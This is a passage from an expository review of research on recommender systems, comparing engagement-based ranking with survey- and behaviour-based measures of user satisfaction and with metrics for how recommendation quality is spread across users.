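The side effect may be specific to politics. The researchers contrast their result with work on Facebook by Agan and colleagues, who defined groups by race or religion. In that work, ranking by engagement showed people more from their own group, and ranking by stated preference showed them less. One explanation is that people often favour their own race or religion by reflex and disown that bias when they think about it, whereas they favour their own political side partly on purpose.

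### Who the average describes

The loss on political tweets did not affect everyone, since about 30% of participants' feeds contained no political tweets, according to the supplement to *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. For left-leaning users, the engagement feed raised the share of political tweets that came from the right from 8% to 16%. For right-leaning users, 21% of political tweets came from the left in both feeds. Both groups felt worse about the other side after reading the engagement feed's tweets, but only right-leaning users felt significantly better about their own.

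Because 77% of participants leaned left, the average rating of political tweets mostly reflects how the algorithm served left-leaning users. The sample was also younger than Twitter's regular American users, with 53% under 35 compared with 33% in a national survey. The study also cannot show which feed suited a particular person, because with only ten tweets from each feed, chance alone could shift one person's result by about 0.6 points either way, many times the average effect.

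In a later study, *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) found a clearer political difference. They collected the feeds of 715 American X users in September and October 2024 and compared each person's basic values, such as caring, tradition and protecting nature, with the values that a language model detected in posts. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists are in the same order and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

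Posts from the accounts users followed matched the users' values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. But among those posts, X's ranking favoured values that had a correlation of −0.15 with the users' own (−0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans). When the researchers repeated the study, the correlation was −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans. Users of both parties also overestimated how well the feed matched their values, so asking for their general opinion of it might not reveal the mismatch.

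Epstein and colleagues then looked at what people did over the next 24 hours, and different actions gave different pictures:

| Correlation with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People share what they agree with, but they often reply to argue. X gives a predicted reply much more weight than a predicted like, so Democrats who argue with posts they object to may be causing the system to show them more such posts. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The researchers recorded 961 actions by 149 people, and only about 65 of those actions (6.8%) were replies. They say the mechanism still needs a causal test.

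Values are also only indirectly related to satisfaction. Someone who cares most about protecting nature may open X for jokes and be happy with a feed that never mentions the environment. The study is better evidence about which actions reflect people's considered views than about how much they enjoy the feed.

### More activity on a film site

Film recommendations seldom provoke arguments, so engagement is more likely to track satisfaction on a film site. In *Explicit or Implicit Feedback?*, Zhao, Harper and colleagues (2018) ran a field experiment on MovieLens, a film recommendation site run by academics, with thousands of active users. They randomly assigned each of 1,508 volunteers to one of six recommenders and followed each person for a month.

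The main comparison was between a recommender that predicted star ratings and one that predicted positive actions. A positive action meant giving a film at least four stars, opening its details or adding it to a wishlist. A negative action meant giving 3.5 stars or fewer, or clicking "not interested". Three other recommenders combined both predictions and adjusted the mixture as users responded, and the last one was designed to bring users back within a week.

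| What the recommender aimed for | Browsing pages viewed per user | Front-page views with a positive action | Front-page views with a negative action | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate star ratings | 41.8 | 7.4% | 2.0% | 2.89 |
| Positive actions | 72.6 | 14.7% | 5.2% | 3.03 |
| Positive actions, using both predictions | 48.4 | 13.3% | 4.9% | 3.00 |
| The same, plus films' age and popularity | 63.8 | 12.5% | 4.7% | 2.78 |
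| The same, adjusted to each user's history | 41.4 | 14.0% | 6.1% | 3.17 |
| A return visit within a week | 35.2 | 10.1% | 4.1% | 2.62 |

Predicting actions instead of ratings increased browsing by 74% and doubled the rate of positive actions, but it raised the rate of negative ones more than two and a half times. The rating-based system had 3.7 front-page views with a positive action for each one with a negative action, and the action-based system had 2.8. A click-through rate would have recorded only the improvement. (Not every negative action is a complaint, though, since a user may simply be logging a mediocre film they saw years ago.)

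None of the differences in satisfaction among the six systems was statistically significant, but only about 60 people per recommender answered each survey question, so real differences could have gone undetected. If their scores had a standard deviation of 1, the 95% margin of error for a comparison between two systems would be about 0.36 points. The action-based system's lead of 0.14 could then be anything from a loss of 0.22 to a gain of 0.50. The experiment showed a large change in activity, but it measured satisfaction too imprecisely to show much about how it changed.

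Among individual users, those who viewed more browsing pages were less satisfied, and this was the only measure of activity that significantly predicted satisfaction. People go to MovieLens to find a film and then watch it elsewhere, so long browsing may mean that they can't find one. On a short-video app, by contrast, browsing and watching are the same activity, so a long session could mean that someone is enjoying it.

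The recommender that aimed for return visits did not bring people back more often, and its average satisfaction was the lowest of the six. Zhao and colleagues suspect that their model was too simple to link a return visit to the recommendations that came before it. Because there were so few survey answers, the result counts only slightly against the argument that companies should optimise for retention, but it does show that a company can't get the benefits just by changing the recommender's target.

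### Accuracy and satisfaction

Sun, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *What Are We Optimizing For?*, tested whether models chosen for their accuracy on stored data also satisfy people. They compared four deep-learning models from a public leaderboard based on MovieLens data with two older methods, one of which dates from the Netflix contest. In 2023, 445 MovieLens users each rated four lists of twelve films on a scale of 1 to 5, without knowing which model had produced each list.

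The method from the Netflix contest had the highest average satisfaction, at 3.50. One deep-learning model nearly matched it at 3.46, while the other three scored between 3.12 and 3.14. The second older method, which looks for users with similar tastes, averaged only 3.16, so the age of the method doesn't explain the pattern.

Accuracy may still matter to users. The winning method also scored highest when people judged how well the films matched their interests, and in both MovieLens studies this judgement was closely linked to satisfaction. But a high position on the leaderboard did not carry over to new people. Sun and colleagues used the settings published for the leaderboard's dataset without retuning them, so the models may have performed below their best.

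The model whose lists people found most unexpected also scored by far the lowest of the six, at 2.40, on whether people understood why it had recommended those films. A statistical analysis linked such unexpected recommendations to lower trust, and lower trust to lower satisfaction.

Individual comments varied more. Of the 294 people who left one, 52 mentioned only accuracy, while 54 wanted accurate suggestions that were also new to them. Some asked for explanations, but one user trusted MovieLens because the source of its suggestions wasn't obvious. A single level of surprise would suit few of these people well. The survey reached only committed users, who had logged in more than twelve times in the previous year, and just 14% of recipients replied.

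### Feeds that remove what people dislike

If engagement ranking promotes material that people would rather not see, a company could try demoting it. Three pieces of evidence suggest that this need not make the product less appealing. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) describes a two-month experiment that compared an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed and a feed designed to reduce the influence of extreme users. The third feed demoted toxic posts and people who post very often, and favoured constructive conversation. It reduced exposure to toxic posts, and weekly surveys suggested that people enjoyed the platform as much as before.

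This result is good news for anyone who wants calmer feeds, but it casts doubt on the idea that toxic posts are a major source of dissatisfaction. If they were, removing them should have raised enjoyment. People may dislike individual posts without thinking much less of the platform, or a weekly survey may not be sensitive enough to detect the difference.

Piccardi and colleagues found that demoting hostile posts on Twitter did not reduce liking and sharing. At a workshop, 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that using survey answers in ranking can improve retention. This is weaker evidence than a published experiment because the experts were describing their own companies' experience, but competitors in the room could easily have disputed a false claim.

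### What each view can claim

The case for engagement metrics depends on treating a rise in engagement as a measure of how much a product has improved, and the evidence for that is poor. A 74% increase in browsing on MovieLens brought no detectable gain in satisfaction, and Instagram had found much the same with its ranked feed. Defenders of the metrics can still point out that ranking by behaviour did not clearly make people less satisfied overall in either the Twitter or the MovieLens experiment, and that Twitter's feed did slightly better than the chronological one.

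The critics' evidence is strongest on politics, where Twitter's ranking picked more of what people said they didn't want. Their explanation, the two-selves model, has less support. It describes people who can't stop themselves and regret it afterwards, but someone who rejects an angry tweet may simply dislike it. Neither the Twitter audit nor the MovieLens studies measured regret, and none of them covered short video, where impulse should matter most.

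The results also give some support to those who distrust averages. The engagement feed could make a person who uses Twitter mainly for politics worse off and someone who follows sport better off, and the overall gain of 0.06 would not describe the effect on either.

The re-ranked Twitter feed is the best evidence for letting users say what they want, because it had a far larger effect on ratings than any change of algorithm. But users may ask for less political content from the other side, and following their requests can look like failure by the usual measures, as it did when Instagram was judged by viewing time. How much of the Twitter gain a real system could deliver depends on how well it can predict the answers of users it has never asked.

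## Whether one user's satisfaction can be measured

To do in practice what the re-ranked Twitter feed did, a recommender has to estimate how satisfied users would be with items they have never rated. Some companies survey a few users and predict how everyone else would answer. Others treat satisfaction as a hidden cause of behaviour and try to infer it from what people do during a visit or from when they come back.

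### Asking about one video

In January 2026, Meta described a survey it runs in Facebook Reels, its short-video feed. It picks some viewing sessions at random and asks, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" Users answer on a scale from 1 to 5. Meta collects thousands of answers a day, weights them to correct for who sees the survey and who answers it, and reduces each one to a yes or a no.

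The company first used the answers to check its existing rules for inferring interests. Of the videos the rules identified as matching a viewer's interests, only 48.3% matched according to the viewer (the rules' precision). The rules identified only 45.4% of the videos that viewers said matched their interests (the rules' recall).

Meta then trained a small model on the answers. Its inputs include the main ranking model's predictions about each video, and it learns which combinations of them are associated with a yes answer. Precision rose to 63.2% and recall to 66.1%, and the share of all videos judged correctly rose from 59.5% to 71.5%. These figures imply that about 39% of the surveyed videos matched the viewer's interests.

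| Out of 1,000 surveyed videos | Old rules | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Picked, and the viewer was interested | 178 | 260 |
| Picked, but the viewer was not interested | 191 | 151 |
| Left out, although the viewer was interested | 215 | 133 |
| Left out, and the viewer was not interested | 416 | 456 |

Always answering "not interested" would have been correct for about 61% of the videos, slightly more than under the old rules. The survey model is much better, but more than a third of its picks are wrong.

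Meta added the model's score to its ranking formula and ran an A/B test on more than 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. If 39% of ratings were high before the change and the 5.4% is a relative increase, the new share is about 41%, or roughly one more well-matched video in every 47.

### Three questions compared

A video can match someone's interests and still disappoint them, as a dull clip about a favourite team would. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) compared Meta's interest question with two others. They ran the three surveys separately on a large platform's video feed in 18 countries, asking each question straight after a video.

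The researchers then built a model to predict whether a person would return the next day, based on their activity on the current day and over the previous 28 days, and on details of the person and the video. They added the answers to one question at a time to see whether the predictions improved. The table gives the AUC, which is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen person who returned above one who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Low-signal users are people the system has little behavioural data on.

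| Answer added to the model | Number of answers | AUC, all users | AUC, low-signal users |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.830 | 0.630 |
| How well the video matches the user's interests | 58,872 | 0.838 | 0.635 |
| Whether the video was worth the user's time | 76,263 | 0.828 | 0.632 |
| How likely the user is to return for more posts like it | 63,708 | 0.860 | 0.700 |

Only the question about returning made a significant difference, and it helped most with low-signal users. For them, an answer of "very likely" raised the predicted chance of a return by 8.3 percentage points, more than any like, share or comment did.

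The test favours the question about returning, because that question ought to predict returns. "Was this video worth your time?" comes closest to asking about satisfaction, and its failure to predict next-day return has two possible explanations. The value of a single video may hardly affect whether someone opens the app the next day. Or people may return whether or not the videos were worth their time, in which case next-day return is a poor test of satisfaction. The study can't separate these explanations. In the version published in 2026, Bakhshi and colleagues added a warning that their results cover only short-term returns and do not establish longer-run value for users.

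The result for low-signal users may not hold in the live system. The model improved because it had each person's own answer. In the live system hardly anyone has answered, so a second model predicts the answer from the video's features and from expected and past engagement. Low-signal users have little past engagement, and the paper doesn't report separately how well the second model predicts their answers.

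The researchers also found that no single engagement signal predicted the survey answers well. They reasonably take this as evidence that the survey adds new information, but it also makes the answers harder to predict from engagement. Their system therefore acts only when its prediction is fairly clear. It promotes a video when the predicted chance of a positive answer is above 76%, and about 80% of those positive predictions are right. It demotes a video when the chance is below 38%. The target accuracy for those predictions is only 60%, so about two in five demotions would be mistakes.

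In a 14-day A/B test, clicks on "not interested" fell by 2.6% and sessions per user rose by 0.03%. For someone who opens the app twice a day, 0.03% is one extra visit in about four and a half years. The change matters to a company with a huge number of users, but it is almost no help in judging whether any one of them is satisfied.

### Fewer than 100 answers per million views

Companies show few surveys because surveys interrupt people. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, attaches a survey to about 0.5% of views, and users respond to fewer than 2% of the surveys (Li, He and colleagues, 2026, *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*). A million views therefore produce about 5,000 surveys and fewer than 100 answers.

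At that rate, someone who watches 100 videos a day gives fewer than four answers a year on average, and someone who watches ten a day gives fewer than one every two and a half years. If a person is satisfied with 70% of the videos they watch, a company needs about 81 answers to estimate that share directly to within ten percentage points. The heavier viewer would take over 22 years to give that many, and their tastes would have changed many times by then.

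*USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that TikTok trained on survey answers, which were meant to correct for the weaknesses of behavioural data. Measuring how well the model ranked videos for each user requires several answers from the same person about different videos, and TikTok also had too few of these to calculate the score. The researchers instead checked the model's rankings against likes, shares, reports and dislikes, which are plentiful but are themselves behavioural data.

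Most users' satisfaction scores are predicted from other people's survey answers. The model might learn that people who finish a cooking video and share it usually say they were satisfied, then apply this to someone who has never seen the survey. Predictions can still differ between users because their histories differ. But if someone shares videos mainly to mock them, the model will keep overestimating that person's satisfaction, because it has no survey answers from them to correct the error.

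### Keeping rare answers from being swamped

The scarcity of survey answers also causes problems in training. A ranking model learns continuously from clicks and watch time. If each survey answer counted as just one more example among more than 10,000 views, it would hardly affect the model.

Kuaishou's system, EASQ, uses separate parameters to learn from the answers. The main network converts the details of a user and a video, x, into a list of numbers, W₀x. A small add-on computes a second list, BAx, where A and B are narrow matrices. If W₀ were a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, it would have a million parameters. An add-on of rank 8 would have only 16,000, so it could learn from much less data.

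Two branches of the model use the sum of these lists, one to predict behaviour and the other to predict survey answers. Training the behaviour branch can change W₀ but not the add-on, and the reverse holds for the survey branch. This prevents clicks from overwriting what the add-on has learned from survey answers, and a few strange answers from disrupting the main network.

Only the behaviour branch ranks videos for users, so EASQ also has to transfer the lessons of the survey to it. It takes pairs of videos, one that satisfied and one that did not, and adds a penalty to the training objective:

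total loss = behaviour loss + λ₁ × survey loss + λ₂ × alignment loss

The alignment loss shrinks as the behaviour branch's preference for the satisfying video grows relative to the survey branch's preference. The company still decides how much the survey answers count, because it sets λ₁ and λ₂.

Li and colleagues tested EASQ for seven days in two parts of the platform. Satisfied answers rose by 0.9% in one and 0.5% in the other, while dissatisfied answers fell by 0.7% and 1.1%. Watch time also rose by about half a percent in both, so the answers improved without a loss of engagement.

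They also checked whether the answers were meaningful. People who said a video had satisfied them watched and interacted with it more than they usually did, and dissatisfied people did so less than usual. This helps to rule out random tapping, a possibility the TikTok researchers raise. But it is weak evidence that the answers measure satisfaction, because the company introduced the survey on the grounds that behaviour can mislead.

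### Correcting for people who do not answer

Even many answers would mislead if the people who gave them were unusual. The standard correction gives more weight to answers from people who seldom respond. *Recommendations as Treatments* (2016) applied this idea to training and evaluating recommender systems, using the estimated probability that each rating would appear in the data.

Suppose a company shows 1,000 surveys to keen users and 1,000 to reluctant ones. Keen users answer 4% of the time and are satisfied with 80% of videos. Reluctant users answer 1% of the time and are satisfied with 50%. The company receives 40 answers from keen users, 32 of them positive, and 10 from reluctant users, 5 of them positive. The raw result is 37 out of 50, or 74%, but the true average is 65%.

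To correct it, the company divides each answer by the probability of getting it. A keen user's answer then counts as 1/0.04 = 25 and a reluctant user's as 1/0.01 = 100:

(32 × 25 + 5 × 100) / (40 × 25 + 10 × 100) = 1,300 / 2,000 = 65%

The correction works, but half the estimate depends on ten people, and the 50 answers are only about as informative as 32 equally weighted ones. With response rates of one in a thousand, a single careless tap could shift the result noticeably. Engineers therefore often set a minimum for the response probability, which *Going Beyond Popularity and Positivity Bias* (2024) describes as trading bias against variance. With a minimum of 2%, a reluctant user's answer would count as 50 instead of 100, and the estimate would be 70%. That estimate would vary less from one sample to the next, but it would correct less than half of the error.

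TikTok uses a second model to estimate how likely a user is to answer a survey. One of its most useful inputs is the number of surveys the user has answered before. In the quarter of cases where a response was least likely, Yu and colleagues found that weighting raised the satisfaction model's AUC from 0.71 to 0.855. But they could check the predictions only against answers from reluctant people who did respond, and people who never respond may differ even from them.

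Another approach divides users into subgroups, for example by country and activity, and weights each subgroup by its share of all users. This fails when there are too many subgroups for the number of answers. Eighteen countries, five age bands and four levels of activity make 360 subgroups, and 100 answers would leave most of them empty. *Scalable Online Survey Framework* (2019) compares this approach with fitting a statistical model across subgroups, which lets a company use more characteristics because the model can estimate an empty subgroup from similar ones. That is useful for a platform's average, but the estimate for a person in an empty subgroup then comes from the answers of people in other subgroups, which are even less direct evidence of that person's satisfaction.

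#### When the answer affects who responds

All these corrections assume that people with the same recorded characteristics are equally likely to respond whether or not they are satisfied. Suppose 70% of a group are satisfied, but satisfied people respond 1% of the time and dissatisfied people 2%. Only 54% of the answers will be positive. If the company's records show no difference between these people, the company will weight all their answers equally and still get 54%.

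Ratings can also overstate satisfaction. *Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings* (2018) used the text of customer service chats to infer how people who left no rating would have rated them, and concluded that these people had probably had worse experiences than those who left ratings. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the inferred ratings came from a model trained on people who did leave ratings.

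A correction for nonresponse that works for one survey question may not work for another. *Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data* (Lafférs et al., 2026)uses people's own ratings of an American election survey interview as a sign of how willing they had been to take part. Allowing for that willingness changed the estimates for life satisfaction far more than those for another question in the survey. It is unclear how much it would change estimates of satisfaction with a video, so a company can't assume that a correction developed for interest will also work for enjoyment.

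*User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (2019) points out that random assignment doesn't remove the difficulty, because a new version of a product can change who answers as well as how satisfied people are. Suppose 70% of users are satisfied under both the old ranker and the new one. Under the old ranker, everyone responds 2% of the time, so 70% of the answers are positive. Under the new one, dissatisfied users' response rate drops to 1%, so 82% of the answers are positive even though satisfaction hasn't changed. The rise in high ratings on Facebook Reels could in principle include such an effect. Meta's weighting would remove it only if the people who stopped answering differed in some way Meta had recorded.

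### Satisfaction as a hidden variable

A different approach avoids surveys or uses them as only one source of evidence among many. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli and colleagues treated value as a variable that can't be observed directly but influences what people do. Psychologists treat intelligence similarly, inferring it from test answers.

To connect the hidden variable to behaviour, the method needs an "anchor", which is one action whose meaning the researchers are willing to assume. They chose Twitter's "See less often" button and assumed that users never value a notification when they click it. In the simplest case, where other behaviour is related to the button only through value, the rest follows from a ratio:

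P(not valued | behaviour) = P(see less often | behaviour) / P(see less often | not valued)

In a hypothetical example, users value half their notifications and click "See less often" on 1% of all notifications. Since they never click it on notifications they value, they must click it on 2% of the rest. If they click it on 0.1% of the notifications they retweet, then they did not value 0.1% / 2% = 5% of those notifications and valued the other 95%.

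Assuming that users click the button on 2% of unwanted notifications gives the wrong answer for notifications they open, because people often have to open something before they know they dislike it. Suppose users click the button on 1.4% of the notifications they open. The 2% rate implies that 1.4/2 = 70% of those had no value, which would make opening a notification a bad sign. If users click the button on 4% of the unwanted notifications they open, the share without value falls to 1.4/4 = 35%.

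Twitter's data raised the same difficulty. The researchers fitted their model to three days of notifications. Without a link between opening a notification and using the button, the model estimated only a 32% chance that a click indicated value. Adding the link raised the estimate to 65%. The version with the link put the chance at 77% for watching a video and 93% for replying.

The change from 32% to 65% came from one assumption about how people behave, with no change in the data. The researchers preferred the fuller model because its results matched their expectations, such as a favourite counting for more than a click. They also assumed that users valued half of the notifications chosen by Twitter's algorithm and none of those sent at random. These choices make the method better at ranking actions than at measuring how satisfied anyone is.

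The figure for replies also looks too high, because people often reply in anger. People who enjoy an argument, or want to win one, may not want to see less of it. If so, the anchor would record their angry replies as valuable. Milli and colleagues did not test their measure against engagement because they expected the two to differ. They suggested checking it against surveys, which would bring back the problem of who answers.

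### Subtracting habits and video length

The Twitter model gives an action the same meaning whoever performs it. But a like from someone who likes everything is weaker evidence of satisfaction than a like from someone who rarely likes anything, and watching for 30 seconds means something different for a 30-second video than for a three-minute one. *Mend the Measurement Gap* (Chang, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model that YouTube tested on Shorts, its short-video feed, is meant to remove such differences.

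For each action, such as a like, a skip or a completed view, the model adds two parts:

log-odds of the action = baseline(video length, session, user's habits) + gain × value

The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), so increasing them always raises the probability. The baseline predicts the action from three things unrelated to how well this video suits this user. It learns separately, and the value part accounts only for what the baseline leaves unexplained. The gain is a positive number that the model learns for each action.

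Suppose one user likes 20% of videos of a certain kind and another likes 1%. If a video adds 1 to the log-odds for both, the first user's chance of liking it rises to 40% and the second's to 2.7%. The model assigns equal value to these two increases, whereas a ranker that compared raw probabilities would score the video as a far better match for the first user.

Value has three components, which reflect how much of a video people watch, how actively they respond, and whether their response is positive or negative. Actions such as dislikes and survey answers help determine the third. YouTube ranks videos by only the first and third, because a strong reaction is not evidence of enjoyment unless it is known to be positive.

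The model predicted some actions better than the system it replaced and others worse, as measured by PR-AUC. This score ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model is better at finding the cases where the action occurs.

| Action | Previous system | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.252 | 0.319 |
| Dislike | 0.0038 | 0.0054 |
| Watching to the end | 0.690 | 0.672 |

Chang and colleagues argue that the drop for completed views is a good sign. People finish short videos more often whether or not they enjoy them, and the new model did worse on videos under a minute but better on longer ones. This fits their explanation, but a model that was simply less accurate on short videos would produce the same pattern. Predicted watch time rises with video length while the value score based on watching stays roughly flat, which is better evidence that the model removes the effect of length.

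In a 14-day A/B test, the model raised YouTube's "primary viewer enjoyment metric" by 2.67%. The paper does not define that metric, so outsiders can't tell whether it comes from surveys, behaviour or both. The paper also uses "value" to mean only what the observed signals imperfectly measure, not long-term value to the user.

This method accounts for differences between people better than the others here, but it corrects only for their general habits, not their particular weaknesses. If someone can't resist celebrity gossip and watches it for longer than anything else, the extra time is above their baseline and counts towards value. A dislike or a negative survey answer could offset it, but people rarely give either.

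The subtraction also limits how well the score measures a person's overall satisfaction. Someone whose recommendations are always poor will watch and like little, and the baseline will include most of this as if it were habit. The model can then identify the best videos available to that person but not detect that they are all bad. The score is better suited to ranking one user's videos than to comparing how satisfied two users are.

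### Inferring value from return visits

The System-2 recommenders proposed by Agarwal and colleagues estimate each user's satisfaction separately, without survey answers. The method relies on the assumption that impulse brings people back soon and that real value keeps bringing them back for longer. It has to estimate which videos produce which effect.

The method describes each video by a list of numbers and averages the lists for all the videos in a session. It gives each user two lists, one for what appeals to their impulses and one for what has value to them. To measure how well the session matches each of the user's lists, it multiplies the session's list by that list, item by item, and adds up the results. A better match means the session triggers more visits of that kind. The method then searches for the lists that make the user's actual visiting times most likely. If someone's visits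 cluster in the hours after they watch gossip but continue for days after they watch woodworking, it will estimate that woodworking has more value to them.

Agarwal and colleagues proved that, with enough data, this procedure recovers the correct lists if the two effects fade at different speeds, the sessions cover a wide enough variety of content, and what the system shows does not depend on when the user visited before. A normal recommender breaks the last condition because it updates its choices after every visit.

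Getting enough data from one person is difficult. In one simulation, the researchers used 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions each for a single artificial user, which would take someone who opened an app ten times a day about 280 years to produce. They suggest pooling the records of people who behave alike, which would make the method practical but would measure a group rather than one user. The errors were also large when impulse and value faded at the same speed. No one has yet checked on a real platform how different those speeds are.

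### How wording and timing change the answer

Survey results depend on which question a company asks. Bakhshi and colleagues averaged each user's answers within a type of content and found that answers about returning correlated at 0.63 with answers about time well spent and at 0.58 with answers about interests. These correlations are substantial, but even at 0.63, one answer accounts for only about 40% of the variation in the other.

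The relationship also varied by subject. For subjects such as motivation, learning and do-it-yourself, people's intention to return was more closely related to whether the video was worth their time (0.69) than to whether it matched their interests (0.55). For celebrities, technology and fashion, the relationship with interests was stronger (0.65 against 0.51). A company that switched from one question to another could therefore end up promoting different subjects while describing both versions as more satisfying.

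A feed's measured satisfaction rate also depends on when the survey appears. Kuaishou shows its survey only after someone has watched at least seven seconds or half of the video, so that people judge something they have seen. This is sensible, but it leaves out most of the videos that users reject at once. Bakhshi and colleagues showed their surveys whether people watched or skipped, which includes those rejections but also asks about videos that people barely saw.

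Nearly all these surveys are about a single video and appear just after it plays. A person might be satisfied with each of 60 videos and still wish they had gone to bed after the tenth. Their answers about individual videos would not reveal this, and adding up 60 good answers would make the evening look like a great success. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that their measure misses the context of a whole session, and propose surveys about sessions as future work. Those would produce even fewer answers, at most one for a session of 60 videos.

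The reported gains are also averages, so recommendations could have got worse for many users even where the average improved. Researchers can't identify those users from the survey data. At Kuaishou's rates, someone who watches 100 videos a day would give about 0.14 answers on average during a two-week test, so most people would give none under either version.

A company could come closer to measuring individual satisfaction by surveying a small number of people much more often. If 2,000 volunteers each rated 81 videos, the company could compare each person's satisfaction rate with the model's prediction and see how often the prediction was badly wrong. The Twitter audit obtained about 20 ratings from each participant in a single survey, so a few sessions per person might be enough. But people who agree to rate 81 videos are likely to be unusually keen, and the model may well be least accurate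 for those who would never volunteer.

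## How to measure the spread of quality across users

Suppose a company can score how well the system serves each user, from 0 to 1. The score might be NDCG, a click rate or a predicted survey answer. With a hundred million users, the company can't inspect every score, so it needs a few summary statistics that would reveal a badly served minority.

### Scores computed within each user

For a ranking model, AUC is the chance that a clicked item scores above an unclicked one. Researchers sometimes pool all users' items before computing it, and a model can then get a high AUC without ranking each user's items usefully.

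Suppose one user clicks on nine of ten items and another clicks on one of ten. A model scores all of the first user's items at 0.9 and all of the second user's at 0.1, so its scores don't distinguish clicked from unclicked items for either user. The pooled data contain 100 pairs of one clicked and one unclicked item. The model orders 81 of them correctly and one wrongly, and ties the other 18. Counting each tie as half gives a pooled AUC of 0.90, but the AUC within each user is 0.5.

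*SAILRec* (2026) therefore reports, alongside the pooled figure, an AUC computed for each user and then averaged with equal weights. *MMBee* (2024), which tests recommendations for live streams on data from Kuaishou, uses that average and a version weighted by impressions, meaning the number of items each user saw:

UAUC = (1/N) Σ AUCᵢ

GAUC = Σ (impressionsᵢ × AUCᵢ) / Σ impressionsᵢ

If the twenty heavy users on the hypothetical platform had an AUC of 0.80 and the eighty light users had 0.55, UAUC would be 0.60 and GAUC 0.75.

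Even UAUC leaves out many of the users who matter most here. AUC is undefined for a user who clicked on nothing, because there is no clicked item to compare with the others. About 60% of the light users in that example had no clicks, so the average would exclude them.

Software libraries can also calculate metrics with the same name differently. *Quality Metrics in Recommender Systems* (2022) compared how libraries calculate AUC and found values of 0.283, 0.688 and 0.858. One library shortens each user's list before computing the score. Another weights users by how many items they rated and skips those for whom the model got everything right or everything wrong. A published AUC is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers say how they averaged it.

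### Summaries of the low end

UAUC is still a mean. The alternatives give more weight to low scores, and they can disagree sharply. Suppose three systems give the same eight users these scores, sorted from lowest to highest:

- A: 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0
- B: 0, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8
- C: 0.05, 0.05, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5

| Summary | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
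| Median | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Mean of the lowest quarter | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Geometric mean, zeros raised to 0.00001 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Geometric mean, zeros raised to 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Lowest score | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

Quantiles are the easiest of these to explain. The tenth percentile is the score that a tenth of users fall at or below, and the median is the fiftieth percentile. But a quantile describes only one point, so it doesn't reflect changes elsewhere in the distribution. Low quantiles are also often zero. In the film experiment by Ekstrand and colleagues, the tenth percentile was zero for the old algorithm, the proposed replacement, and a baseline that recommended popular films. The ninetieth percentiles were 0.163, 0.173 and 0.134, so the differences showed up only among better-served users.

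The mean of the lowest quarter uses more of the data. With n users ordered from worst to best, it is (1/k) Σ uᵢ over the first k, where k = n/4. It ranks B first in the example because B's two lowest scores have the highest total. It ignores everyone else, so halving the scores of the top three quarters would not change it, provided they stayed above the bottom quarter. Diaz tested a version that gives extra weight to the very lowest scores, and all 21 beer recommenders got the same result.

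The geometric mean multiplies the scores together and takes the nth root:

G = (u₁ × u₂ × … × uₙ)^(1/n)

A proportional change counts the same at any score, so doubling a score of 0.1 matters as much as doubling one of 0.4. A single zero would make the whole product zero, so researchers replace zeros with a small number, and the choice of that number can change the ranking. In the table, C ranks first when zeros become 0.00001, the value Diaz uses, and last when they become 0.01. The measure also gives enormous weight to changes nobody would notice. Raising one user's score from 0.00001 to 0.001 counts as much as raising another's from 0.01 to 1.

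### Worst case and leximin

Judging each system by its lowest score puts C first but can't separate A from B. All 21 of Diaz's recommenders tied in this way, and search systems often do too. Diaz also compared systems entered in a 2021 contest to rank passages of text for a set of queries, and 83% of them tied on their lowest NDCG for the top ten results.

Leximin breaks such ties by sorting each system's scores from lowest to highest and favoring the system with the higher score at the first position where they differ. A and B both have a lowest score of 0, but B's second-lowest score is 0.3 and A's is 0.2, so leximin ranks the systems C, B, A, the reverse of their ranking by mean.

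The rankings of real systems can change almost as much. In Diaz's search data, one system ranked sixth by mean score and 36th by leximin, while another rose from 31st to ninth. The recommenders' rankings changed less. The table adds Diaz's other measures to the earlier comparison of leximin with the mean. The last column gives the number of pairs out of 210, calculated from Diaz's correlations.

| Measure | Systems tied (films, beer, books) | Pairs ranked differently from leximin (films, beer, books) |
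|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 21, 21, 21 | No ranking |
| Low-quarter score | 4, 21, 8 | Not comparable because of ties |
| Geometric mean | 0, 0, 0 | 26, 15, 5 |
| Share of users with a relevant item in the top ten | 0, 0, 0 | 22, 23, 7 |
| Mean | 0, 0, 0 | 34, 24, 9 |

The share of users with at least one relevant item in their top ten comes close to leximin here and is far easier to explain to a manager. It treats a user with one relevant item the same as a user with ten, but it shows how many users got none. When scores can take only two values, leximin and the mean put systems in the same order, and Diaz found that their rankings also become more similar as scores become coarser.

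Leximin's weakness is that even the smallest difference among the worst-off users overrides any difference among users above them. Suppose one system gives a single user 0 and 999 others 0.9, and a second gives that user 0.01 and everyone else 0.02. Leximin ranks the second system first, as the difference principle requires. Leximin also ranks systems without measuring how much better one is than another, which makes it hard to weigh an improvement against its cost or test it for statistical significance.

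### Who gains and who loses

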